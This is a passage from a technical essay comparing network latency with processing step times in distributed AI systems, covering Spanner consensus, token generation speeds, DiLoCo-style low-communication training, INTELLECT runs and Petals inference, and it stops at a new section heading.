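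Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, explains in the same article that GPUs share their results and then update the model together, so one slow part leaves all the others idle. In Bonato and colleagues' model of the Grok-1 recording, raising the latency between machines from 4 microseconds to 1 ms lengthens the training step on 4,096 GPUs from about 11 to 31 seconds. On 16 GPUs, the same change adds less than 0.3% to the step time. If all 22,500 messages in the slowest chain had to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta, the step would take more than two minutes.

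In practice, engineers change the order of the work, which the model assumes is fixed. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain that Meta keeps each copy of a language model within a single building. Only the exchanges between copies, which tolerate delay better, cross between buildings.

### The cost of agreement in a planetary database

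Google's Spanner is a database that can keep copies of the same data on several continents and still behave as a single database. If one user changes a record, nobody elsewhere can then make a conflicting change based on the old version. Google Cloud's *Demystifying Cloud Spanner multi-region configurations* and related documents describe how this works. One copy acts as the leader. A change then goes through these steps:

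1. The user's computer sends the change to the leader, directly or through a nearer copy.
2. The leader records the change in its log and sends it to the other copies that have a vote.
3. Each of these copies records the change and replies.
4. Once a majority of the voting copies, including the leader, have the change, the leader makes it final and informs the user.

The leader can't skip the third step. If it confirmed a change immediately and then failed before its messages got through, the remaining copies would choose a new leader that had never received the change. The new leader might then accept a conflicting change, and two users would have confirmation of incompatible facts. To prevent this, the leader must send the change to other copies and wait for them to reply that they have it.

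The leader needs replies only from enough copies to make a majority, so it doesn't have to wait for the farthest one. With five voting copies, including its own, it needs the two fastest replies. If three of the five are in the same region, the wait is short, but losing that region would leave the database without a majority. To survive the loss of any one region, a database must spread every majority over at least two regions. Each change then takes at least one round trip between regions, however fast the computers are.

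Google Cloud therefore lists low write latency as an advantage of keeping all copies in one region, and higher write latency as a disadvantage of using several. The online retailer Wayfair (2020) compared Spanner with a conventional database on its own premises. In the best case, with the database in North America and the client in the central United States, reads and writes took twice as long. In the worst case, with a client in Germany and a database configured for three continents, latency was up to 15 times as high. If the leader is in the central United States, a client in Germany waits about 124 ms on a network like Microsoft's for its request to arrive and the answer to return, plus any time the copies need to reach agreement.

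Companies can reduce the delay by choosing their regions carefully. *Cloud Spanner Region Configuration for Topology Service* explains that GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, chose two regions in the eastern United States because they had the lowest latency between them. GitLab also planned read-only copies in other parts of the world. These can answer local users quickly because, as Google notes, reads do not need a majority, but a fast local answer may be slightly out of date.

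If each decision depends on the last, the round trip limits how many times a second the copies can agree. With Microsoft's figures, the limit is about 14 times a second between Virginia and California and fewer than four between London and Auckland. Independent decisions can be made at the same time, so the total number of changes can be much higher.

### The measured latency ratios

The table uses one-way delays and a 2 GHz clock. For the longer routes, the one-way delay is half the measured round trip.

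| Level | Distance | Light in glass | Measured delay | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 3 cm | 0.15 ns | 0.12 µs | 235 |
| Within a rack | 2 m | 10 ns | 0.79 µs | 1,600 |
| Across a data center | 100 m | 0.5 µs | 1.2–3.6 µs | 2,400–7,300 |
| Between nearby buildings | 3 km | 15 µs | about 60 µs (estimate) | about 120,000 |
| Virginia to California | 4,000 km | 20 ms | 35–37 ms | 70–74 million |
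| London to Auckland | 18,300 km | 92 ms | 133 ms | 266 million |

At first, the ratio grows much more slowly than the machine's width. A data center is more than 3,000 times as wide as a chip, but its ratio is only 10 to 30 times as high, because equipment causes most of the delay at both scales. Making a machine smaller than a building therefore reduces its ratio much less than calculations based on the speed of light alone would give. Beyond a few kilometers, the ratio rises almost in proportion to distance.

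If the step is one clock cycle, a single GPU has a ratio of 235, compared with about 0.5 to 4 for connections in the human brain. The GPU still works as a single device, although its processing units are hundreds of cycles apart. The clock cycle is therefore a doubtful choice for judging whether a much larger system can also work as a single device.

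## What counts as one step of an AI system's thinking

A large language model needs hundreds of billions of additions and multiplications to produce a token, and it can't do them all at once. The token passes through a stack of layers, often about 100, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a large table of the model's stored parameters. The model can't start the next token until this one is complete. One processing step could therefore mean a clock cycle, a matrix multiplication, a layer or a token. A token commonly takes 20 ms, or 40 million clock cycles.

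### Why a token took 20 milliseconds

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil 2024) criticizes the common comparison between a GPU's clock rate and the firing rate of neurons. According to the post, an Nvidia A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, because fetching the data and starting the operation take thousands of cycles. A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip's capacity takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two sequential multiplications per layer therefore needs at least 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 ms, per token. That allows at most 50 tokens a second, which was typical of large models in early 2024 and is not far from human reading speed.

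The limit applies only to tokens in sequence. A GPU can work on many texts during the same 20 ms, but it can't start the next token in any of them until the current one is finished. Erdil therefore prefers to compare total arithmetic. He estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations per second, about the same as one H100 GPU, and concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. One reader objected that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, over 100 times what a programmer usually writes. Erdil replied that a model can gain speed by giving up quality, so token speed alone is a poor measure of thinking. This dispute is about the amount of thinking. It doesn't affect the latency ratio, which depends only on the length of a step, or Erdil's argument against using the clock cycle as that step.

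Memory is another reason why tokens take so long. To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that an H100 needs 24 ms to read all 80 gigabytes. A model that fills the memory can't exceed 41 tokens a second, whatever the clock rate. Several GPUs can divide the reading among them, but they then have to combine their results several times in every layer. The time per token becomes

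$$t_{\text{token}} = L\,k\,t_{\text{exchange}} + t_{\text{work}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the number of exchanges in each layer, and $t_{\text{work}}$ is the time for memory reading or arithmetic, whichever is longer. In the usual design $k$ is 4. It falls to 2 if the two halves of each layer run side by side.

Adding GPUs reduces the time spent computing but increases the time spent exchanging data, so beyond a certain number, more GPUs slow the model down. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, Erdil finds that 26 GPUs are best and give at most 234 tokens a second. By his equations, dividing this model among GPUs is faster than running it on one GPU with enough memory only if a signal between neighbors takes less than about 130 microseconds, the time it takes to cross roughly 25 km of fiber.

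### Token speeds in 2026

Most services still run at about 2024 speeds. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens a second. That was 23 times the speed of the median provider, which therefore ran at about 43 tokens a second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). That implies Fable 5 produces about 68 tokens a second, or one every 15 ms.

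Cerebras gets its speed by making each processor from a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. The parameters stay on the wafer, so the processor avoids slow reads from separate memory. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) reports 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models with trillions of parameters. The newer CS-4 system exceeds 4,400 tokens a second on the smaller GPT-OSS-120B, according to *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026).

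The fastest hardware runs only one model. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a product from Taalas that builds the model directly into its circuits. Each token takes 59 microseconds. The model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, which Taalas compressed to three or six bits each, so this speed is not yet available for the most capable models.

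Processing a prompt is easier to speed up than generating an answer, because the prompt's tokens are all known in advance and can go through each layer together. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system that uses GPUs for the prompt and wafer-sized chips for the answer. The token is a natural step only for the answer, where each token depends on the ones generated before it.

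### Layers and the hundred-step estimate

A model with 100 layers that produces 50 tokens a second spends 200 microseconds on each layer. Kimi K3, which Chieng uses as an example, has about 3 trillion parameters and 93 layers. At 2,000 tokens a second, it spends 5.4 microseconds, or about 11,000 clock cycles, on each layer.

The number of layers is close to an old estimate of how many steps, one after another, the brain takes to recognize a picture or a word. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, while people can complete such a task in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for about 100 steps. They argued that the brain therefore does a great deal in parallel, since no ordinary computer program could recognize a picture in 100 instructions.

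On this analogy, a layer corresponds to one step of a neuron, and a token corresponds to a quick act of perception. The match is loose because designers choose the number of layers, each layer contains several multiplications in a row, and the brain's number of steps depends on how long a step is. If a step is a membrane time constant of 15 ms, 20 steps fit into 300 ms. A reader of Erdil's post who assumed steps of 1 ms arrived at 187 for a simple reaction. Still, all these counts are within about a factor of ten of the number of layers, while a token on fast hardware takes about a million clock cycles, so the layer is a much better counterpart to the neuron's step than the clock cycle is.

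A step could also be a whole reasoning episode, meaning all the work that leads to an answer. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a doctorate-level test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. If the models took the questions one at a time, they averaged 16 and 113 seconds per question. An episode can also depend on slow events outside the model. Nakamura cites a driver bug that the programmer Linus Torvalds traced with AI help over 24 test patches and 18 reboots. Generating tokens faster would not have shortened that work much. A training step is another possible unit longer than a token, at about 11 seconds in the Grok-1 run that Bonato and colleagues modeled.

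### A hundred layers spread over a planet

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and its processors must combine their results twice in each. Every token then needs 200 exchanges, one after another. According to SemiAnalysis, a signal took 5 microseconds to travel between wafers in the Cerebras system before the CS-4. If each exchange takes that long, together they add 1 ms to every token. If the processors are at opposite ends of a continent, each exchange takes at least 20 ms, and a token takes at least 4 seconds. If they are on opposite sides of the Earth, an exchange takes 100 ms and a token takes 20 seconds. An answer of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, would take nearly nine minutes across the continent and 43 minutes across the planet.

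These times assume that every processor sends its results directly to all the others, so an exchange takes only one crossing. If eight processors instead pass the data around a ring, one exchange takes 14 transfers in Erdil's equations. If every transfer crossed the continent, a token would take 56 seconds.

The same model can run much faster if each of four sites holds 25 complete layers. All the exchanges within a layer then stay at one site, and a signal leaves only after the token has passed through 25 layers. Three transfers take the token through the four sites, and a fourth returns the result to the first site so that the next token can start. The waiting time is 80 ms across a continent or 400 ms with transfers to the far side of the Earth, in both cases a fiftieth of the earlier figure. The continental model produces about 12 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The planetary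 one produces about 2.5, roughly the pace of slow speech.

Cerebras already divides models in this way, though over meters. The parts of a layer exchange data within one wafer, and only intermediate results move to the next, as Cerebras explains for Kimi K2.6. According to PaPoo's *Cerebrasが「3兆パラメータ級」を回すやり方を分解してみる* (2026), a Japanese summary of Chieng's article, Kimi K3 needs 59 wafers in a row, and each transfer takes about 2 microseconds. That adds up to 118 microseconds per token, nearly a quarter of the time per token at 2,000 tokens a second. If the wafers were 20 ms apart, the transfers would take 1.2 seconds per token. A model that spans long distances should therefore have few stages, with as much of the model as possible at each site.

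The hardware can work on other texts while it waits. If the four-stage model takes 1 ms per token when all its parts are in one place, each site works for a quarter of a millisecond on each token. When the sites are spread across a continent, each one then waits 80 ms before it can work on the same text again. About 320 texts would keep all four sites busy, but each text is a separate train of thought, and none would go any faster.

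One train of thought can go faster if the system guesses ahead. In speculative decoding, which Erdil describes, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps them up to the first one it rejects. If it accepts each drafted token with probability $\alpha$ and the small model drafts $\gamma$ of them, his formula gives an average of

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

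tokens per pass. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and eight drafted tokens, this is about 4.2. The continental model would then produce around 50 tokens a second, the same as an ordinary service in 2024, and the planetary one about 10. The small model has to be at a single site for this to work, so a planetary system would do most of its sequential guessing locally and use the long links for checking.

### The latency limit on training

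In a training step, a model processes a batch of examples layer by layer, then goes back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If each multiplication and its data exchange together take at least $t_L$, a training step for a model with $L$ layers takes at least $4Lt_L$. With their value of 9 microseconds for $t_L$, the minimum for a 100-layer model is 3.6 ms.

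Training steps also have to follow one another, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. A larger model needs more steps, because the usual rule is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and beyond a certain batch size, extra text in each step helps very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batches of 4 million tokens. At 3.6 ms per step, about 2 billion steps fit into three months, enough to train a model with some 440 trillion parameters. The training would take about $2 \times 10^{31}$ arithmetic operations, and no number of GPUs could complete a larger run in three months. The largest run by late 2024 used about $10^{26}$ operations.

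The limit is inversely proportional to the square of $t_L$, because longer steps leave time for fewer of them, and fewer steps mean both a smaller model and less text. The largest possible run would be about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations if every exchange crossed a continent, and $2 \times 10^{23}$ if every exchange went to the far side of the Earth. The second figure is around a five-hundredth of the largest run in 2024.

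These low figures apply only if each layer is spread over the whole distance. Each site can instead train a complete copy of the model on its own share of the batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that the signal delay then occurs only twice per step. Two crossings to the far side of the Earth add 200 ms, less than 2% of an 11-second step. Researchers have also tested training methods in which the copies exchange results far less often.

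The limit for a single site is uncertain too. If the useful batch size grows faster with model size, as one group's experiments suggest, the limit could rise to $3 \times 10^{36}$ operations, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Lower latency would help less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that $t_L$ could fall at most about tenfold with anything like present technology, which would raise the limit a hundredfold. Cerebras hardware has since achieved part of that reduction, though in generating text, which is a much lighter task than training. It runs Kimi K3 at 5.4 microseconds per layer, or under 3 microseconds per multiplication on average. Training at that speed would raise the limit about tenfold.

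### The ratio for each step

The table compares these steps with one-way delays of 2 microseconds in a data center, 20 ms across a continent and 100 ms to the far side of the Earth.

| Processing step | Duration | Data center | Continent | Far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycle | 0.5 ns | 4,000 | 40 million | 200 million |
| Shortest matrix multiplication on an A100 | 4.5 µs | 0.4 | 4,400 | 22,000 |
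| Layer, Kimi K3 at 2,000 tokens/s | 5.4 µs | 0.4 | 3,700 | 19,000 |
| Layer, 100-layer model at 50 tokens/s | 200 µs | 0.01 | 100 | 500 |
| Token at 17,000 tokens/s | 59 µs | 0.03 | 340 | 1,700 |
| Token at 750 tokens/s | 1.3 ms | 0.002 | 15 | 75 |
| Token at 50 tokens/s | 20 ms | 0.0001 | 1 | 5 |
| Training step | 11 s | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Reasoning episode | 16 s | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.001 | 0.006 |

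For the far side of the Earth, the ratio ranges from 200 million to 0.006, a factor of about 30 billion, depending on what counts as one step. Increasing the distance from the scale of a continent to that of the whole planet changes the ratio only fivefold.

A small ratio in the lower rows can be misleading. If the step is a 1 ms token, the ratio for the continent is 20, but the model with every layer spread across the continent runs 4,000 times slower because signals cross it 200 times per token. Likewise, a reasoning episode of 12,000 tokens would take 80 minutes on the planetary four-stage model, even though one crossing takes a tiny fraction of 16 seconds.

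The ratio predicts the slowdown correctly if a step is defined as the work a part can do before it needs a distant signal. In the four-stage model, a step is a quarter of the work for one token and takes 0.25 ms. The continental ratio is then 80, and a token takes 81 times as long as it would in one place. When every layer is spread out, a step takes about 5 microseconds and the ratio is 4,000. When each site trains its own copy, a step takes seconds and the ratio is far below 1.

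A reader of Erdil's post pointed out that the interval between a neuron's spikes is no more a unit of useful thought than a clock cycle is. A fair comparison with the brain has to use similar units on both sides. If a layer corresponds to a membrane time constant, the ratio of signal delay to step time is about 2 to 4 for the brain's longest connections. For a signal to the far side of the Earth, it is 500 at 2024 speeds and 19,000 on fast 2026 hardware, or roughly 100 to 8,000 times the brain's ratio.

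If a token corresponds instead to a conscious report of 300 ms, the brain's ratio is 0.17, and the planet's is 5 at 50 tokens a second or 200 at 2,000 tokens a second. The planetary system's disadvantage is then a factor of about 30 to 1,200. This comparison is rougher because both the token and the report already include many internal delays. But under either pairing, the disadvantage is many thousands of times smaller than the factor of a hundred million from comparing neurons with clock cycles.

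### Faster hardware and shorter tokens

The advantage of using tokens as the step shrinks as hardware improves. The ratio for the far side of the Earth rises from 5 at 50 tokens a second to 440 at the CS-4's 4,400. Cerebras says that each wafer in the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the previous generation, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports that a cloud company is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second in a commercial service. Gwern, a writer on AI, argues that human thought is not a natural speed limit and that future systems may be much faster than people even if they are not much more intelligent.

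A token can't become as short as a clock cycle, however, because it still requires a long chain of operations. A reader of Erdil's post noted that multiplying two large matrices takes surprisingly few operations in a row. Circuits can do all the individual multiplications at once, then add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. For a matrix 10,000 numbers wide, this takes 14 rounds of addition. A token that needs 200 matrix multiplications would then take about 3,000 operations in a row, or 1.5 microseconds at one operation per cycle. If that token is the step, the ratio for the far side of the Earth is 67,000, still 3,000 times lower than with a clock cycle.

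Even this speed would require a very small machine. Another reader proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, so that the model could run up to a million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that a chip with $10^{15}$ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometers. Light needs more than 3 microseconds to travel one kilometer, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. The reader answered that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips, each with its own fast clock. Erdil pointed out that signals between the chips would then take more cycles, so each token would still take about as long.

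Larger models also tend to take longer per token on the same kind of hardware. Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. In measurements of Google's PaLM models, the shortest time per token rose from 4 ms with 8 billion parameters to 13 ms with 62 billion and 32 ms with 540 billion. If this rule held for much larger models, one with 10,000 times as many parameters would take 100 times as long per token, which would divide its latency ratio for any given distance by 100.

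## Experiments on AI models spread over slow links

Distance slows a system little if its distant parts seldom need to exchange data. To test how seldom they can do so, researchers have trained language models at several sites that exchange results only once in dozens or hundreds of training steps. They compare the outcome with ordinary training, in which the sites exchange results at every step.

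### Data-parallel training

The usual method is data-parallel training. Each group of processors holds a full copy of the model and takes a share of the current batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This keeps the copies identical, but no group can start the next step until the last gradient has arrived.

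A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so it takes a long time to send. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give a minimum time for one exchange among $R$ processors:

$$\frac{2N}{W}\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)+\varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the size of the gradient, $W$ is the bandwidth and $\varepsilon$ is the latency. Take a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a large number of processors and a link of 10 gigabits per second. The first term is then 32 seconds, and a latency of 100 ms adds only 0.3% to it. Ordinary training over a slow link is slow almost entirely because of bandwidth. A method that sends less data can speed it up enormously, but that is no evidence that the method tolerates long delays.

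### The DiLoCo method

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each site train by itself for hundreds of steps. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, $\theta$.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for $H$ steps. It uses a standard "optimizer", a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.
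3. Site $i$ ends up with parameters $\theta_i$ and sends out the net change, $\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$.
4. The system averages the changes from all the sites.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared parameters. It has momentum, which means that it also carries over part of its movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared parameters and starts the next round.

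If the outer optimizer simply subtracted the average change, the result would be the average of all the copies. Momentum worked better in the team's tests.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Data-parallel training with the same amount of text and computation reached 15.30, so DiLoCo did slightly better while communicating a five-hundredth as often. A single copy that made eight times as many updates in a row did better than both, reaching 14.72, but it took eight times as long.

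The team also varied the interval between communications from 50 to 2,000 steps. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with an interval of 1,000 steps than with 50. Adding workers had diminishing returns. Going from one worker to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but using 64 lowered it only to 14.96, although each worker had its own text and processors. These tests varied how often the workers communicated but did not vary the delay of each message.

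### The cost at larger sizes

Charles and colleagues repeated the comparison for models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss, a measure of the model's errors on unseen text, relative to data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
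| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Loss increases with the number of copies, but the increase is smaller for larger models. Training with one copy involves no separation, yet it achieves lower loss than data-parallel training at every size because the outer optimizer itself improves training. Comparing the multi-copy results with data-parallel training therefore slightly understates the effect of separation. Dividing the training of the 10-billion-parameter model among four sites raises the loss by about 0.5% compared with one copy trained by the same method.

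These small percentages matter because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953, so a 1.1% increase in loss is equivalent to having about 11% fewer parameters. Larger models also train on proportionally more text, so this is equivalent to wasting roughly 20% of the computation. The 0.3% increase for four copies of the largest model is equivalent to wasting about 6% of the computation.

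It is unclear whether the increase in loss keeps shrinking at the size of today's best models. With four copies, it was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion, although the team predicted the training settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them. Longer intervals between synchronizations, up to 300 steps, raised the loss, but by less in larger models.

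Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that Acker and colleagues found their own version of DiLoCo worse than ordinary data-parallel training. DiLoCo seems to need careful tuning.

### Delay as a share of training time

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates every 500 steps. They work for 5,000 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half, between exchanges. A signal takes 100 ms to reach the far side of the Earth, which is 0.002% of that time, and a round trip takes 0.004%. If all the work between exchanges counts as one step, the latency ratio is 0.00002.

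Even with an exchange after every step, as in data-parallel training, the round trip would add only 2%, so DiLoCo's main practical benefit today is sending less data.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to cope with both limited bandwidth and delay. To save bandwidth, the sites exchange a few layers at a time and compress each parameter's change to four bits. To tolerate delay, they continue training while the merged changes are in transit. When the changes arrive, each site can blend the merged layers with the version it has trained in the meantime.

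With two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and an interval of 100 steps, the method matched data-parallel training's loss of 2.45 after 250 billion tokens. It sent 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. The team calculated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, compared with 1,097 hours for data-parallel training.

The delay test used a model with 500 million parameters. The merged changes arrived between 1 and 20 steps late, and the loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to 10 steps. At 10 seconds per step, a 10-step delay lasts 100 seconds, 500 times as long as a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth. Because the team measured delay in training steps, the result does not depend on what causes the delay.

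The effect of delay depends on how long a training step takes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated a minimum of 3.6 ms for a model with 100 layers. At that speed, 500 steps take 1.8 seconds, and sites on opposite sides of the Earth that exchanged updates every 500 steps would spend 10% of their time waiting, even with unlimited bandwidth. If they kept training during the exchange, the merged changes would arrive about 56 steps late, well outside the range that Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tested. A planetary system that trained at close to the maximum speed would therefore have to synchronize less often or use older updates.

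### Training runs across three continents

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the public internet. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 14 machines with eight GPUs each, spread over North America, Europe and Asia. They trained the model on a trillion tokens in 42 days, exchanging their changes to the model every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes.

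| Location of the machines | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| Three continents | 469 s | 83.0% |

Distance seems to cause a substantial slowdown here, but signal delay accounts for very little of it. The machines passed their data around a ring, which takes 26 transfers in a row with 14 machines. If each transfer had a latency of 100 ms, they would add 2.6 seconds, less than 1% of the 469 seconds. Limited bandwidth accounts for much more of the slowdown. The links carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second, and the team found that its private network software slowed intercontinental traffic further.

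Nobody trained an identical model at a single site, so we can't tell exactly how much distributed training reduced INTELLECT-1's quality. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two older Meta models, trained at a single site on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% (LLaMA-7B) and 46.9% (LLaMA-13B). INTELLECT-1 is also between them in size, but it was trained on different text.

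In its largest reported test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the test used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because they gave the conventional run only the minimum bandwidth. Latency could not have caused most of the difference, because even if all 14 transfers around a ring of eight sites crossed the whole country, they would add only about half a second to each training step.

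Training with the same method ran at about the same speed across the eight sites as in a single data center, because each exchange finished within the time of one training step. The distant sites therefore lost almost no time to bandwidth or latency.

Researchers have since attempted larger runs. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet.

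### Training without waiting for every site

In the original DiLoCo, all the sites still wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per step, so each piece is exchanged every 24 steps. A central program called the syncer merges the changes from whichever sites have reported and sends back the result, which arrives about two steps later. A site that has fallen behind misses that merge.

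A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way at eight sites averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data-parallel training. After further training, a 5-billion-parameter version did much better than its data-parallel counterpart at school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but worse on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Differences this large in both directions make it hard to detect a small overall loss in quality from benchmark scores.

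Independence between sites matters more as a system grows, because it has more parts that can fail. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single synchronized group did useful work only 40% of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With 16 independent groups, the figure was 86%. A planet-sized computer would therefore have a reason not to wait for all its parts, even if signals were instantaneous.

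Reinforcement learning can tolerate much longer delays. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the model's parameters change to make successful attempts more likely. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model using attempts generated on volunteers' computers around the world. A central cluster updated the parameters and sent them out, and they took 14 minutes on average to reach the volunteers.

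By the time the volunteers' attempts came back, the central model was two or more rounds ahead, and a round took about 22 minutes in one of the two main experiments. The central training cluster was still rarely idle. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts from a version up to four rounds old were as useful as fresh ones. The volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, so most of the work could be done despite delays of many minutes. All the updates to the model took place at one site.

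### How different the copies become

The copies of a model learn different things between exchanges. In the 2026 experiments, the changes from different sites were almost at right angles to one another for most of the model. Averaging eight equally large changes at right angles gives a change only about 35% as large as each one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore averaged the size and the direction of the changes separately. With 16 sites, this raised the average text score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 52.7 to 54.5.

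Merging also works when the sites train on different kinds of material, at least after 500 steps of separate training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues sorted their training text by content and gave each of eight workers its own portion. The final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 when they divided the text at random.

Some newer methods never make the copies exactly equal. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the sites mix their parameters only partially, which keeps disagreement low without requiring all the sites to synchronize at once. The processors spend much more of their time computing, and the results range from comparable to nearly the same as DiLoCo's. But there is a trade-off between computing time and training stability, which limits how much the copies can disagree.

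In *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, Shah and Blier (2026) propose that sites synchronize in small groups with rotating membership. Network equipment would copy outgoing data and add up incoming data in transit. Shah and Blier illustrate the idea with a model of a nine-city network, and they expect this method to narrow the gap with single-site training, which they call the "gold standard". Both work for the foundation behind the network they modeled, so they have an interest in the result.

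Other methods keep frequent exchanges but send less data each time. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports substantially faster training than with full gradient synchronization, at a similar loss. This is further evidence that training does not need every number from every processor, though it concerns bandwidth more than delay.

In all these methods, the sites repeatedly pull their copies of the model back toward a common version. The longest interval between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps, and Douillard, Feng and colleagues consider a single merge at the end of training inferior to regular exchanges. The experiments therefore offer little guidance about copies that run independently for years or develop different goals. They also measure whether the merged model predicts text well, which is a much weaker requirement than that the sites act as one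 mind between exchanges.

### One model on distant machines

During training, each site can keep working on its own text between exchanges. When a model writes an answer, the work can't be divided this way, because each token depends on the one before. Petals, a system for running large models on volunteers' computers, spreads this sequential process over the internet.

*Petals* (2022) describes a system in which the user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers of a model. The computer converts the text into lists of numbers and sends them through the chain, where each server applies its own layers. The servers store their intermediate results from earlier tokens so they don't reprocess the whole text for each new one. The user's computer then uses the last layer's output to choose the next token, and the process repeats.

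*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Petals ran BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer hardware at about one step, or one token, per second. A typical commercial service produces more than 40 tokens per second. Slow hardware accounts for part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

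A chain like this is slow, but it can be the best option for someone without a large computer. BLOOM-176B needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's GPU has. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) reports that for models above 50 billion parameters, sending intermediate results over a slow network can be faster than repeatedly loading layers from the computer's own main memory or disk. The system is also designed to give the same correctness guarantees as a model on a single machine, so spreading the model out slows it down but doesn't make its answers less coherent.

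Even with faster servers, every token would still have to travel along the whole chain. Training methods like DiLoCo do not remove this delay, because they save time by letting sites work independently, which servers in a chain cannot do. Speculative decoding helps, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference* describes a system that uses it with a model divided between the user's device and a cloud server.

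## Formal arguments on whether one mind needs a round trip within one moment

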